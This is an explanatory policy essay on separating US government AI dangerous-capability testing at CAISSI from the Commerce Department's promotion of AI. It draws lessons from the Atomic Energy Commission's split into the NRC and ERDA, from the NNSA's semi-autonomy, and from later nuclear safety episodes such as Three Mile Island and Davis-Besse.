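# Separating security-critical AI oversight from AI promotion inside a government science agency

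## The question and the degrees of separation

A small center inside the US Department of Commerce tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, while the department's wider job is to help American industry grow. In November 2026 this center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), had $10 million a year and no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Three months earlier, CAISSI's parent agency had joined a national program to accelerate AI innovation.

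Should such testing stay where it is, or move into a unit of its own? If it moves, how independent of the parent department should the new unit be? American nuclear history offers two precedents. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up, effective in 1975. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has run the nuclear weapons program since 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy. Congress was trying to solve a different problem each time, though both cases are easy to cite for the same conclusion.

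CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency whose scientists work on measurement and write technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. The Department of Energy (DOE) funds much more science than NIST does. It owns 17 national laboratories, and *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust Less Oversight*, from the watchdog group POGO, describes their work as ranging from fracking technology to nuclear weapons. Nearly all are federally funded research centers, meaning that a government agency pays for the laboratory and an outside contractor runs it. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, answer to the NNSA.

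### Promotion, regulation and testing

Promotion is a public body's work of funding, advancing or selling a technology. For example, NIST joined the National Genesis Mission in August and assigned two of its efforts there to its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). This is not improper, since governments routinely promote technologies and good standards help an industry sell its products.

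Regulation means setting and enforcing binding rules for a technology's users. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, can prevent a reactor from operating by refusing it a license.

The activity at issue with CAISSI is dangerous-capability oversight, which means testing AI models for abilities that could cause mass harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and deciding what follows from the results. The deciding is harder to place than the testing. ABC News draws a comparison with cars, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests. The agency also shares the data with the public and sets national standards. AI companies have cooperated with government testers by voluntary agreement, and the safety pact that President Trump proposed to them in September 2026 relies on what he called "tremendous self-policing."

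A testing office that cannot forbid anything may still have considerable influence. A published finding can embarrass a company, and a confidential one can change what a president or a general does. But this influence depends almost entirely on whether the findings reach people outside the office and whether those people believe them. The office's position in the government therefore matters more than it would if the office could issue fines.

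Separation of functions usually means assigning promotion and regulation to different officials or bodies, either within one agency or in two. The same idea extends to separating promotion from testing.

### A soft regulator and a leaky laboratory

An official whose success depends on an industry's growth has reasons to go easy on it, even without corruption. A strict finding delays a project the official has defended before Congress. The official feels that delay immediately, while the accident that strictness would have prevented remains hypothetical. The AEC had this problem, and the NRC, in a post on its own history, credits the 1974 law with "separating the regulator from the promoter." Some critics of CAISI's present position have a similar worry, and told ABC News that the center's findings could end up altered or muted in deference to the tech industry. Even if nobody ever alters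 a report, the suspicion does damage because outsiders cannot tell whether a favorable finding has been softened.

Secrecy creates a separate conflict. Science does well when researchers publish, travel and talk to foreign colleagues, but a weapons laboratory has to restrict all three. In 1999, after allegations of Chinese espionage, a presidential advisory panel led by former senator Warren Rudman examined DOE's weapons laboratories. It concluded that security had been a low priority for decades and blamed managers' neglect, organizational disarray and a culture of arrogance. It also noted that security officers had to judge the risk in conversations between physicists whose jargon they only roughly followed.

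The panel thought good science and good security were compatible. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) excerpted testimony on the panel's findings in its policy bulletin: "It is not an either/or proposition." The difficulty also extended beyond the weapons laboratories. *Science and Security at Risk*, by John Hamre in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the work of a later 19-member commission that looked at every DOE laboratory because the department's classified and unclassified activities range so widely.

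These conflicts call for different remedies. A regulator that is too lenient should have a different boss and budget from the promoter. If a laboratory is leaking secrets, it needs a short chain of command in which one person answers for both research and security. Congress took the second approach with the NNSA and put the scientists and the security staff under the same administrator. Under the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Act* (2020), a consolidated text of the law, that administrator is responsible for the weapons programs, for safeguards and security, and for environment, safety and health. By the standard that Congress applied to the AEC, this is not separation, because the official who runs production also vouches for its safety.

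An AI testing center has both problems. Its parent agency promotes the industry, and if a model can help someone make a pathogen, the test results are themselves worth stealing. Addressing one problem can make the other worse, because keeping results secret for security gives officials a respectable reason to withhold the findings that would show whether the center is going easy on companies.

### What kind of precedent the NNSA is

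The NNSA does not regulate private firms. It lists its tasks as maintaining the nuclear stockpile, reducing the danger from weapons of mass destruction, supplying the Navy with nuclear propulsion and responding to radiological emergencies. The companies it supervises are its own paid contractors. The NNSA is a precedent for shielding sensitive government work from a large department's other priorities, but only indirectly a precedent for regulation. The NRC is a more useful precedent for a body that can keep an AI model off the market.

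The difference in scale also weakens the comparison. The NNSA had $25.40 billion for fiscal year 2026 and requested $32.80 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The 2026 figure is about 2,500 times CAISSI's allocation.

### The ladder of separation

The label "independent" is a poor guide to how separate a unit is. ABC News calls CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in the same article that reports that the head of NIST is also CAISSI's acting director. Better tests are who can give the unit orders, who sets its budget, who can dismiss its head, and who can hold back a report. The table applies these four tests to five forms of organization, from the least separate to the most. Congress appropriates the money in every case, so the budget column shows who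 shapes the request or divides the appropriation.

| Form | Orders | Budget | Dismissal of the head | Holding back a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office | Every manager above it, including those who promote the technology | The parent agency, out of its own funds | The parent agency or the department's secretary | Any manager above it |
| Office reporting straight to the agency's head | The agency's head | The agency's head | The agency's head | The agency's head, unless a law sends the report elsewhere |
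| Semi-autonomous agency | Its own head, and the secretary through that head | Its own head, subject to the secretary; Congress sees a separate figure | The president | Its own head or the secretary |
| Independent agency under the president | Its own head and the president | Its own head, subject to the White House budget office | The president, at will | Its own head or the White House |
| Independent commission | A majority of its members | Its members, usually subject to the White House budget office | The president; until 2026 usually only for cause | A majority of its members |

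CAISSI is an ordinary office, which leaves it exposed. In April 2026, a new director lost the job within days. NIST's head later held a post there too, an arrangement known as dual-hatting, in which one official serves in the parent body and the unit at the same time. That official has to care about both thorough testing and the industry's goodwill.

Reporting directly to the head of an agency removes middle managers from the chain of command but does little else to separate an office. In the law that created the NNSA, Congress also gave DOE an Office of Counterintelligence. The energy secretary chose its director, who reported to the secretary, so the office depended heavily on one person's goodwill. Even so, DOE officials had fought over such reporting lines when the White House proposed them in the winter of 1997.

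Congress went further on publication. It required the director to report by March 1 each year on security violations at DOE's facilities to the secretary, the heads of the CIA and the FBI, and four congressional committees. The report had to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. A reporting duty like this requires few resources, and a secretary cannot lawfully withhold the report. Congress could impose one on an office at any level, including CAISSI.

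A semi-autonomous agency is a unit inside a department whose staff take orders only from its own head and, through that head, the department's secretary. The NNSA is the standard example. Under the provisions in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, no other DOE official has authority over its staff, so an assistant secretary for science can advise an NNSA engineer but not give orders. Congress also banned people from holding posts in both the NNSA and the rest of DOE, apart from two posts that the statute exempts, and barred the use of federal money to pay anyone who breaks the rule. A further provision in the code that GovInfo publishes requires the president's budget to list the NNSA's request separately. Congress can therefore see the size of the request, but not who argued for a smaller one.

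The NNSA's autonomy is subject to the secretary's approval. In the Department of Energy's text of the law, the administrator may set policies for the NNSA "unless disapproved by the Secretary." Protection for findings is also narrow. The chain-of-command rules may not be interpreted as preventing the weapons laboratories and plants from sending technical findings to DOE, the president or Congress. This lets a scientist bypass a superior embarrassed by the findings, but it creates no right to tell the public.

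Autonomy also adds administrative costs. The NNSA has its own general counsel and staff for personnel, legislative affairs and public affairs. A center with $10 million a year could spend much of its budget on such staff, leaving less for testing models.

An independent agency under the president, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, has no secretary above it. The Rudman panel offered Congress this structure as its alternative to semi-autonomy for the weapons program. This structure protects a unit from a department's priorities but not from the White House's.

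CAISSI's recent history shows why the difference matters. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The plan changed only whom the officials reported to. CAISSI remained a unit of the Commerce Department, so its staff would move closer to the president without gaining an agency of their own. Some observers told ABC News that this proximity might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and they may be right as long as the president wants the tests done.

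An independent commission sits outside any department and is led by several members with fixed terms instead of a single head. The NRC has five. According to the NRC, Congress tried to secure its independence with bipartisan appointments, an office of regulatory research and a substantial research budget. The research money matters because a regulator that can run its own experiments does not have to rely on the promoter's data. Federal law also requires such commissions to hold most of their formal meetings in public, which makes disagreements harder to hide.

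For decades the main attraction of a commission was that the president could not fire its members at will. The Supreme Court removed most of that protection on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It struck down the rule that a president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and it overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed such rules. The vote was six to three, Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the decision exposes the heads of most independent regulatory agencies to dismissal at will.

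The Federal Reserve fared better in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, in which a majority of five left Lisa Cook in her post as a governor while her lawsuit continues. Bomboy stresses that the ruling was narrow, and the majority relied on a national tradition of shielding central banking from politics. An AI commission could not easily claim that tradition. If it could bar a model from sale, it would exercise executive power much as the FTC does, and *Slaughter* would probably apply to its members. A president who disliked its findings could then dismiss the members, though he would have to remove several people, and the Senate would have to confirm their permanent successors.

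## The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator, 1946 to 1975

Congress created the AEC to keep atomic energy in government hands. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, barred private firms from owning reactors or the nuclear material that fuels them. Five commissioners, appointed by the president to staggered five-year terms, set policy, and a general manager ran daily operations. According to Buck's *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1983), Congress gave the agency unusual freedom. The AEC could hire scientists outside the civil service system, and it controlled the technical information in its field. Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses, to oversee the agency.

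The AEC took over the wartime bomb project's laboratories and factories on January 1, 1947. For two decades, it spent most of its time and money on weapons. At first it had no private reactors to regulate.

In 1954, Congress passed a second Atomic Energy Act, which let utilities own reactors. The act required the AEC both to encourage "widespread participation" in developing and using atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), which Walker wrote as the NRC's historian, Congress acted quickly because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build a civilian nuclear industry first, and because they wanted to show that atomic energy had uses besides bombs. The need for electricity had little to do with the hurry.

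The conflict was obvious early on. In 1956 the legal scholar John Palfrey, who later became an AEC commissioner, wrote that Congress had "tried to have its cake and eat it, too." Gross (1976) quotes him in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a law journal note on the AEC's critics.

The AEC licensed nuclear plants in two steps. A utility first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC could grant if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the chosen site without undue risk to the public. Once the plant was finished, the utility needed a license to load fuel and operate it. The AEC could therefore let construction begin while safety questions remained open, which suited a young technology whose designs kept changing.

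The AEC also courted the companies it licensed. In January 1955 it offered to do research for them in its laboratories, subsidize some of their own research, and waive fuel charges for seven years. Commissioner Willard Libby worried that year that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the industry before it got started. Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted to move even faster, and tried in 1956 to make the AEC build six reactors itself. The AEC's congressional overseers were therefore also promoting nuclear power, and the agency had to keep producing evidence that private industry was making progress.

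### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956, a group of utilities called the Power Reactor Development Company applied for a permit to build a nuclear plant at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. They planned to name it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The company's president, Walker Cisler, also ran Detroit Edison.

The design was a fast breeder. Most reactors use water or another material to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder keeps the neutrons fast and uses the spare ones to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, so it can produce at least as much fuel as it consumes. Liquid sodium carries away the heat, but it can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

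Mazuzan and Walker (1984) reconstruct the case from the AEC's internal records in *Controlling the Atom*. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, had followed the company's plans since early 1955. That November, scientists at the AEC's small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho ran a risky test with reduced coolant. An operator used the slow shutdown method instead of the fast one, and part of the core melted within two seconds. Earlier tests had shown that, under some conditions, the reaction sped up as the core got hotter. It should slow down as the core heats, so that the reactor partly regulates itself. Nobody could yet demonstrate that the much larger Detroit reactor would be free of the problem.

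The panel's chairman, Rogers McCullough, reported to the AEC's general manager on June 6, 1956, that there was "insufficient information" to assure the public's safety at the site. The panel had found no proof of danger, but it wanted more experiments and doubted that the results would arrive before the company hoped to start the reactor. Its most cautious members wanted a full-scale prototype at a remote site first. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist and one of the more optimistic members, wrote in a follow-up letter that a prototype would help because new technologies always brought surprises, some of which would be "matters of apparently trivial detail."

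The AEC tried to keep the panel's report private, but commissioners exposed it. On June 28, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss was defending the pace of private industry before a House subcommittee when he mentioned that he would attend the plant's groundbreaking on August 8, although the agency had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who often clashed with Strauss, read the panel's conclusions into the record to support a request for more research money.

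Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked for the full report. AEC officials feared that publishing advice on a pending case would inhibit their advisers. They offered Anderson a copy if his committee would keep it "administratively confidential," and he refused. They also turned down a request from Michigan's governor. But Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, had already given the company a copy in mid-June. The commissioners learned of this while preparing for a hearing that autumn, and they released the report and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

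Price's staff agreed with the panel about the unsolved problems but were more hopeful about solving them. They had no laboratory or research budget to test this, so they depended on the company, the panel and the AEC's own reactor developers for data. At the start of August, the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray dissenting. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program."

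The company had promised many of the experiments the AEC's safety panel wanted, and the permit did not allow it to operate the reactor, so the AEC had not simply overruled its experts. McCullough told his colleagues a week later that the commissioners had not gone against the panel's advice. Brooks had written that the panel should take the most cautious view and leave the AEC to decide how much risk to accept. But the people weighing that risk were also responsible for the program that would suffer from delay. Once a company had spent tens of millions of dollars on a plant, denying it an operating license would be much harder than denying it a permit.

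Three labor unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit on August 31. Their motives were mixed, since they favored publicly owned power, it was an election year, and Anderson had encouraged them. They still obtained the first public hearing on a nuclear plant's safety, which ran from January to August 1957.

The AEC assigned a separate group of staff to the hearing so that the officials advising the commissioners would not also be arguing the case. Other decisions undercut this separation. Price told employees not to testify voluntarily except for the agency, and warned outside consultants that they might break conflict-of-interest laws. No nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Midway through the hearing, the AEC announced a contract giving the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, later called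 the agency's dual role "an invitation to schizophrenia."

Anderson had his staff study whether to split the AEC in two. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. They proposed more openness instead. Anderson attached their proposals to a bill the AEC badly wanted, which would insure reactor owners against the cost of a major accident. Private insurers offered at most $60 million per reactor, and the government would add $500 million. The Price-Anderson Act passed in August 1957. It made the safeguards panel a statutory body and required publication of its reports on license applications and a public hearing on each application. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them to get the insurance.

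The AEC kept its position as the Fermi case continued. In 1960 a federal appeals court sided with the unions, holding that the AEC needed a firmer finding of safety before allowing construction near so many people. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 1961 by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion accepted the AEC's reading of the law, under which the full safety finding could wait until the operating license. In dissent, Justice William Douglas argued that a company's investment would bias that later decision. The Supreme Court's ruling left the AEC, more than the courts, responsible for keeping its promotional aims out of its early safety decisions.

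The reactor partially melted down in October 1966 after a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium. Nobody was hurt. The accident was close to the kind of surprise Brooks had described ten years earlier.

### Estimating a disaster

While Congress was considering the insurance bill, its members wanted to know how bad a reactor accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which the AEC funded, estimated the harm in a March 1957 study known as WASH-740. They assumed a reactor about thirty miles from a city of a million people. In their worst case, half of the radioactive material produced by fission escaped in unfavorable weather, killing 3,400 people, injuring 43,000 and causing $7 billion in property damage. If the containment building held, they expected hardly anyone outside to be harmed.

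The scientists had no good way to calculate the odds. The experts they consulted guessed anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, a range so wide that the study could support almost any position. The damage estimate was more than twelve times the $560 million of insurance that Congress went on to provide. But the AEC had a practical reason to publish the study in 1957, because alarming losses helped justify the insurance that reactor builders were demanding.

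The incentives had changed by 1964, when the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study before Congress renewed the insurance law. Utilities now wanted to build reactors that were several times larger and close to more cities. AEC officials hoped that better safety equipment would bring the estimates down. Instead, the new calculations put the worst case at up to 45,000 deaths, because nobody could prove that the equipment would always work. The AEC did not publish the results. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee in 1965 that an accident could be worse than the 1957 study suggested, but he gave no new casualty figure. The working papers became public in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

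The AEC could have published both the death toll and the assumptions behind it, with an explanation, though there was a fair argument for caution because newspapers would have printed the toll and left out the assumptions. Anderson's 1957 reforms covered the panel's reports on individual plants, not the agency's general research, so they did not help here.

### Separate offices, the same commissioners

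The AEC responded to its conflict of interest by separating regulation from promotion internally. In 1961 it appointed Price to a new post, Director of Regulation, reporting directly to the commissioners. Until then, the licensing staff had worked under the general manager, who also ran the development programs. In 1963 Price's staff moved from the AEC's headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to separate offices in Bethesda.

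This change mattered because reactor developers could no longer give orders to the people reviewing reactors. From 1962, Congress also allowed the AEC to send license applications to three-member boards, whose members, Gross notes, came from outside the agency's staff. The regulators had reached the second rung on the ladder of separation, an office reporting directly to the agency's head. Critics pointed out that the same five commissioners still made the final decisions on both promotion and regulation.

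The new office soon had more work than it could handle. Walker reports that utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants were designed for 800 megawatts or more, but engineers had operating experience only with plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew about sevenfold. The time needed to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months over the same period. Utilities complained bitterly, and one executive compared licensing to the Spanish Inquisition.

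The AEC's spending similarly favored development over regulation. In fiscal year 1969, it spent $239 million on developing and regulating civilian reactors, of which $9 million went to regulation. Regulation's share had reached 14 percent by 1974, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), its report on the bill that would split the agency. The regulators had one laboratory, in New Jersey, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities as a whole were worth $9.7 billion.

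### The emergency core cooling dispute

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the core. The emergency core cooling system is backup equipment that pumps in more water. It has to work within minutes at most, under violent conditions that engineers cannot safely recreate in a commercial plant.

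In the early 1960s, regulators worried less about emergency cooling because they trusted the containment building to hold the radioactivity even if the core melted. Larger reactors weakened that assumption because they produced more decay heat and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. At the safeguards panel's urging, the AEC set up a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was unlikely but could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. From then on, public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling systems, which nobody had tested at anything like full scale.

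The AEC had planned such a test since the early 1960s. Its Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor in Idaho would show what happened when a reactor lost its coolant. But the Division of Reactor Development and Technology controlled the budget for safety research, and its director, Milton Shaw, answered to the general manager. His division's priority was the breeder, which Seaborg called "a priority national goal." The safeguards panel and the regulatory staff objected as the AEC diverted money from LOFT and other safety research to breeder development, but they could not stop it. Weak management and design changes also delayed LOFT.

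The 1961 separation kept Shaw from telling the regulators how to judge a reactor, but he could still decide which experiments they had to rely on. The regulators could only ask for tests. The commissioners could have overruled Shaw, but like him, they wanted the breeder reactor.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests for LOFT. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the water escape through a break, and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90 percent of it poured out through the same break. The tests showed that engineers' methods for predicting the course of an accident had missed something important. They did not prove that commercial systems would fail, because the simulated core was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the coolant followed different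 channels.

The results came when utilities were short of power and wanted faster licensing, and when Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and even withheld information from the Joint Committee. Price asked a task force to write a paper on the problem within a month. Before the task force had finished, the commissioners decided to publish interim requirements for cooling systems, which Price announced on June 19, 1971. They forced some plants to run at lower temperatures and produce less power, so the AEC did impose costs on industry. Seaborg also asked the White House budget office for more money for safety research on ordinary reactors, which he had never done before.

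The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded in 1969, called the requirements vague and meaningless. The AEC agreed to a general hearing on the subject, hoping to avoid fighting over it at every new plant. The hearing opened in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Its transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages.

The most damaging witnesses came from the AEC's own laboratories. Philip Rittenhouse, a fuel specialist at Oak Ridge, testified that he doubted the interim requirements were adequate and named colleagues who agreed. J. Curtis Haire, who worked for the contractor running the Idaho tests, described pressure from Shaw's division over what his staff could report about safety problems. Some of the AEC's regulators had also criticized the requirements in internal memos that came out during the hearing. The witnesses and regulators objected that the AEC claimed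 more certainty than the experiments supported. Few of them thought reactors should close, and Walker stresses that laboratory scientists did not use the critics' alarmist language.

The AEC issued a final rule at the end of 1973. Among other changes, it lowered the temperature limit for the metal tubes around the fuel during an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The engineering dispute ended in a fairly modest revision. When LOFT finally ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than predicted. The AEC may well have been right that the cooling systems would work, but it lacked the evidence to say so in 1971, largely because it had spent the money on something else.

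### Calvert Cliffs and two new chairmen

The AEC looked like industry's advocate on warm-water discharges as well as on reactor accidents. Nuclear plants release a great deal of warm water, which can harm fish. In the late 1960s the AEC refused to regulate these discharges, arguing that the 1954 Act covered only radiation, and federal courts agreed. But the agency also opposed bills that would have given it the power, unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive.

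The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC complied as narrowly as it could. It planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental issues only if someone raised them. It also put off any such review until March 1971. Its regulatory staff was already overwhelmed, and the AEC feared that more reviews would greatly lengthen licensing.

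Environmental groups sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC, saying the agency's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act." The ruling required the agency to weigh environmental harm itself in its licensing decisions, even if no one objected to a plant.

By then the public distrusted even the AEC's strict decisions. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the AEC-funded laboratory in Livermore, had claimed in 1969 that the radiation dose the agency permitted would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year if everyone in the country received it. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most specialists thought the real risk was far smaller. The AEC nonetheless proposed new design targets in June 1971 that would cut permitted releases about a hundredfold.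 Many critics doubted that it would enforce them. Walker quotes a student who found a government-funded radiation expert persuasive but said "we can't believe him. He works for the government."

James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office, replaced Seaborg that summer and tried to change how the AEC saw its job. He persuaded his colleagues not to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling, a decision that angered utilities with plants almost ready to open. In October 1971 he told industry executives in Bal Harbour, Florida, not to expect the AEC to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles." He argued that the agency had been right to protect the industry in its early years, but that the industry was now growing up and the agency should act mainly as a referee.

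Schlesinger impressed some environmentalists, though the disputes over cooling systems and nuclear waste continued. He could change the agency's tone and some of its decisions, but not its legal duty to promote nuclear power. His good intentions could guide the agency only while he was chairman, and he left in early 1973.

His successor, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, addressed the research problem more directly. In the spring of 1973 she moved safety research out of Shaw's division into its own office. Shaw soon left the agency. Safety research no longer competed with the breeder inside one division, but Ray put the new office on the general manager's side of the AEC, so the regulators still did not control it. When the Senate Committee on Government Operations examined the office in 1974, it had a staff of 54, who managed research by outside contractors, mostly in AEC facilities.

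### The case for a joint agency

The AEC's defenders had a good argument against splitting the agency, at least in the 1950s. Almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC, its contractors or the companies it was helping, and much of the relevant data was secret. When Anderson's staff advised against a split in 1957, they expected a separate regulator to have trouble finding competent people, and they were probably right. The regulator would also have needed the AEC's laboratories for its experiments. A split then might have produced a formally separate regulator that knew little about the reactors it was regulating.

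Developers also had strong reasons to care about safety, because they knew that one serious accident could destroy the industry. Research on how a reactor behaves helps both the people building it and the people checking it. Reactor designs were also changing too quickly for regulators to rely on fixed rules. Walker credits the AEC's regulators with demanding high standards and making conservative assumptions, often over industry's protests. The controversies of the early 1970s tended to obscure that work.

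This defense weakened as the industry grew. By 1974 the regulatory division employed 1,400 people, so finding staff was no longer an obvious obstacle. The argument was also a reason for regulators to work closely with developers and use their laboratories, but not for developers to control the regulators' research budget or for commissioners to withhold inconvenient findings. The 1956 safeguards panel had plenty of expertise even though its members did not run the breeder program.

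### The 1974 split

Critics had called for separate agencies since the Fermi dispute, without success. In 1971 Nixon proposed a new natural resources department that would have taken over the AEC's research policy and funding, but the AEC would have kept its operations and identity. He first proposed separating the AEC's regulators on June 29, 1973, as part of a plan to reorganize the government's energy programs.

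The energy crisis moved that plan forward. Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, and in a televised address on November 7, Nixon asked Congress to consider the energy research agency separately from his more controversial proposals. In its June 1974 report, the Senate Committee on Government Operations said the bill's first purpose was to consolidate federal energy research to make the country self-sufficient in energy as early as 1984. It described separating regulation from promotion as an "additional purpose," a response to growing criticism of the AEC's conflict of interest.

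Walker, who calls his account of the years after 1971 preliminary, writes that Nixon also wanted a separate regulator because it could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. Industry could therefore support the reorganization for faster licensing, and its critics could support it for stricter oversight. Nixon had proposed the split almost four months before the embargo, so the embargo was not the original cause. But it took an energy shortage to make Congress act on a conflict of interest that had been public knowledge for 17 years.

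The complaints about the AEC had more influence on the details. The administration's bill would have kept the regulatory division's structure and allowed the sitting AEC commissioners to run it under a new name, without new Senate confirmation. It would also have left the regulators dependent on outside contractors and the new energy research agency for safety studies. Environmental groups told the Senate committee that they feared the research agency would be biased toward nuclear power and that they wanted a stronger regulator.

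The committee rewrote much of the bill. It required Senate confirmation for all the new commissioners and gave safety research its own director inside the regulatory agency. The research provision was meant to close a gap that the cooling dispute had exposed, and the senators argued that without it the separation of regulation from development would be incomplete. The White House budget office expected the regulators' operating budget to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million in the first year, with about three-quarters of the increase going to safety research.

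President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The AEC's two successors, the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), began work on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). ERDA inherited the national laboratories, the breeder reactor program and the weapons program, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC got its own research office, but nearly all of its staff came from the AEC, and it still needed the national laboratories, run by the agency that promoted nuclear power, for many of its experiments.

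## What separate regulators fixed and did not fix, 1975 to 2026

The NRC was four years old on March 28, 1979, when a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system, which the AEC had defended through a year and a half of hearings, started as it should have. But the operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor held too much water, and cut the flow. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and Devanney writes in *TMI Lessons* that the accident did no detectable radiation harm to the public.

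President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 its members called for fundamental changes in the NRC's organization, practices and, "above all", attitudes. Devanney points out that they underlined the whole sentence. They thought that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy had survived the split and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. This is not surprising, since nearly all of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC.

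Many of the Kemeny Commission's other findings had little to do with promotion. Regulators had focused for years on the sudden break of a large pipe and paid much less attention to small leaks or control room operators. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the emergency flow. Their reactor was running at low power, so they had time to recover. The NRC knew about the incident but did not effectively warn other plants. Three Mile Island's training program met the NRC's standards, which the commission called "shallow," according to Time's *Energy*. A regulator can make mistakes like these without wanting to help the industry. The NRC's staff had come to treat compliance with the rules as proof of safety, and the 1975 separation from promotion did not change that.

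The commission wanted to replace the NRC's five-member panel with an independent agency in the executive branch, according to Bowdoin College's *President Carter’s Measured Response*. Its members preferred a single administrator who would clearly be in charge, even though the president could dismiss that person at will. Carter kept the five commissioners and gave their chairman more power. Wellock and Boyle write that the NRC also survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

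After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required better operator training, stationed more full-time inspectors at the plants, and set up an office to study incidents such as the one at Davis-Besse. The utilities founded their own institute to inspect one another's plants. No American power reactor has melted down since. The NRC deserves some of the credit, but the utilities also had good reason to change, having seen a new plant worth hundreds of millions of dollars ruined in a morning.

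The NRC's independence came into question again in 2001, over the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The staff suspected cracks in the top of the reactor vessel and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The plant's owner objected, and the NRC let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the reactor's pressure. In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to save the company money. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed this. A regulator has to give some weight to cost, and a few weeks' delay may have looked reasonable at the time. Still, the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, and it had made a concession much like those that had discredited the AEC.

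### The complaint that the NRC is too strict

Nuclear companies and their supporters in Congress complain instead that the NRC is too slow. Its officials have to answer for approving a reactor that later fails, but usually not for taking three extra years to review a safe one, and since 1975 nobody at the agency has gained anything when a plant opens. The NRC also bills applicants roughly $300 an hour, so the company, not the agency, pays for a slow review. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for NRC review. Delaying a reactor also causes deaths from coal smoke if it keeps a coal plant running.

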